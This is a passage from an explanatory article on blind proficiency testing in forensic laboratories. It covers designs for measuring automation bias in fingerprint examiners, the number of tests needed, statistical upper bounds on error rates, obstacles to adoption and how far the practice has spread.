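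In those real cases, individual examiners called between 13.3% and 27.1% of AFIS results a possible match. These rates don't show who was more accurate, because the examiners had different prints and nobody knew the sources. Giving every examiner the same disguised prints from known sources could show this.

### Planting a misleading candidate

Blind tests could measure automation bias directly if the laboratory also controlled the candidate list, as researchers did in the 2012 casework experiment. To test for missed matches, it could randomly assign examiners to see the true source listed first or twelfth. To test for false identifications, it could leave out the true source and list a close non-match first or twelfth instead, keeping the other candidates the same.

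Houston already creates difficult firearms tests by using two guns of the same type. For fingerprints, a laboratory could use look-alike prints from a research library, under invented names, so that a mistake wouldn't send detectives after a real person. The laboratory would have to record the first examiner's conclusion before anyone verified it, because a good verifier could correct the examiner's mistake and so hide the bias.

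The number of tests needed depends on how often examiners make mistakes. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the tests are independent:

| Effect of moving the candidate | Tests in each position | Time at ten tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| Misses rise from 5% to 15% | 140 | 2 years 4 months |
| False identifications rise from 10% to 20% | 200 | 3 years 4 months |
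| False identifications rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 38 years |

In 2018, Houston's target for fingerprint comparisons was ten disguised cases a month. At that rate, a single laboratory could study false identifications only by using very misleading pairs, like those in the Chinese proficiency test. The results would show how much rank matters on such pairs, but not how often examiners make mistakes in ordinary work.

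### How much a clean record proves

A laboratory with no errors in its tests could still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without an error, an error rate of 1% is still plausible. One error in those 300 tests would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

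An error rate should count only tests in which that error was possible. Houston's director reported 189 toxicology tests without a mistake in 2017. He could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3% for samples containing alcohol, but only that it was below 9% for samples without it, because there were far fewer of those. In the fingerprint tests, about 220 searches didn't return the true source. Examiners made no false identifications in those searches, so the upper bound on the rate of false identifications is about 1.4% for such searches.

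To show that the error rate was below 0.2%, a laboratory would need about 1,500 tests without a mistake, which would take more than 12 years at ten a month. If ten examiners shared the tests equally, each would get 12 a year, and five years without a mistake would show only that an examiner's error rate was below 5%.

Blind tests are much better at exposing examiners who often make mistakes than those who rarely do. In the 2025 study by the FBI and Noblis, one participant falsely identified about 16% of non-mated pairs. A test with twelve non-mated pairs of similar difficulty would have an 88% chance of catching such an examiner at least once, if the laboratory checked the answers before verification.

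### Obstacles

Small laboratories have the most difficulty, since some have fewer than ten employees and can't assign two of them to inventing cases. Mejia and colleagues suggest that laboratories form a consortium to share materials and experience. Houston has already given some of its blood samples to other laboratories. Each laboratory would still have to do some of the work itself, because its tests must resemble what the police send it.

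Police cooperation is easier to arrange in Houston, where one force sends most of the evidence, than in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose laboratory serves more than 100 agencies. The Allegheny laboratory could begin with one agency it trusts to keep the tests secret. Officers friendly with examiners might warn them about a test, which is another reason to route communication through a case manager.

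Disguised cases are harder to run when they involve a database search. Houston got permission to put invented people in the local AFIS, but when the law review article appeared, it had failed to reach a similar arrangement for the state and national DNA databases. Its DNA tests therefore stop before the database search.

Laboratory directors also worry that defence lawyers will use mistakes on blind tests against them in court. Lawyers may well do so, but a laboratory that avoids testing for that reason leaves the same mistakes in its casework. Mejia and colleagues compare blind tests to flight simulators, where airlines treat a crash as a chance to learn.

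Houston told its staff about the programme in advance and reported little resistance, though some people had expected examiners to resent the deception. In *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 examiners, those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favourably than the other examiners did. Experience may have reassured them, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt blind testing.

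The extra work is a more serious objection. Brooks (2023), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*, counted about 180,000 requests for fingerprint work in the United States in 2020, and a backlog of 43,900 at the end of the year. Adding disguised tests equal to 5% of requests would mean about 9,000 tests a year. If examiners made no errors on them, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.03%. Laboratories follow different procedures, however, so a pooled figure might not describe any one of them. A laboratory with a long backlog could start with fewer tests and concentrate on close non-matches.

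### How far the practice has spread

According to *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (Burch, Durose and colleagues, 2016), 27% of US crime laboratories used blind tests in 2002, but only 10% did in 2009 and 2014. In 2014, 39% of federal laboratories used them, compared with 5% to 8% of state, county and municipal ones. In 2016, a council of presidential science advisers said it expected blind tests to be widely used within five years, at least in large laboratories.

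There appears to be no later national figure, so it is hard to say how far that has happened. In 2022, Houston's staff wrote in *Blind testing in firearms* that few forensic laboratories had adopted blind tests and published the results. In June 2026, Scurich and Albright were still calling for comprehensive reform of proficiency testing.

No police face recognition unit appears to have published results from a blind testing programme. A test would be fairly easy to set up, because the evidence is only an image. A volunteer could appear in staged security footage. In half of the tests, the unit's gallery could include another photograph of the volunteer under an invented name. In the other half, any lead would be wrong and would probably name a real person, so someone would have to intercept it before a detective acted on it.

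Blind testing is harder where detectives run their own searches, because they would know that a test case wasn't one of theirs. Low search volume also limits testing. Detroit averages just over 100 searches a year, so a 5% target would produce about five tests a year. After ten years without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 6%.
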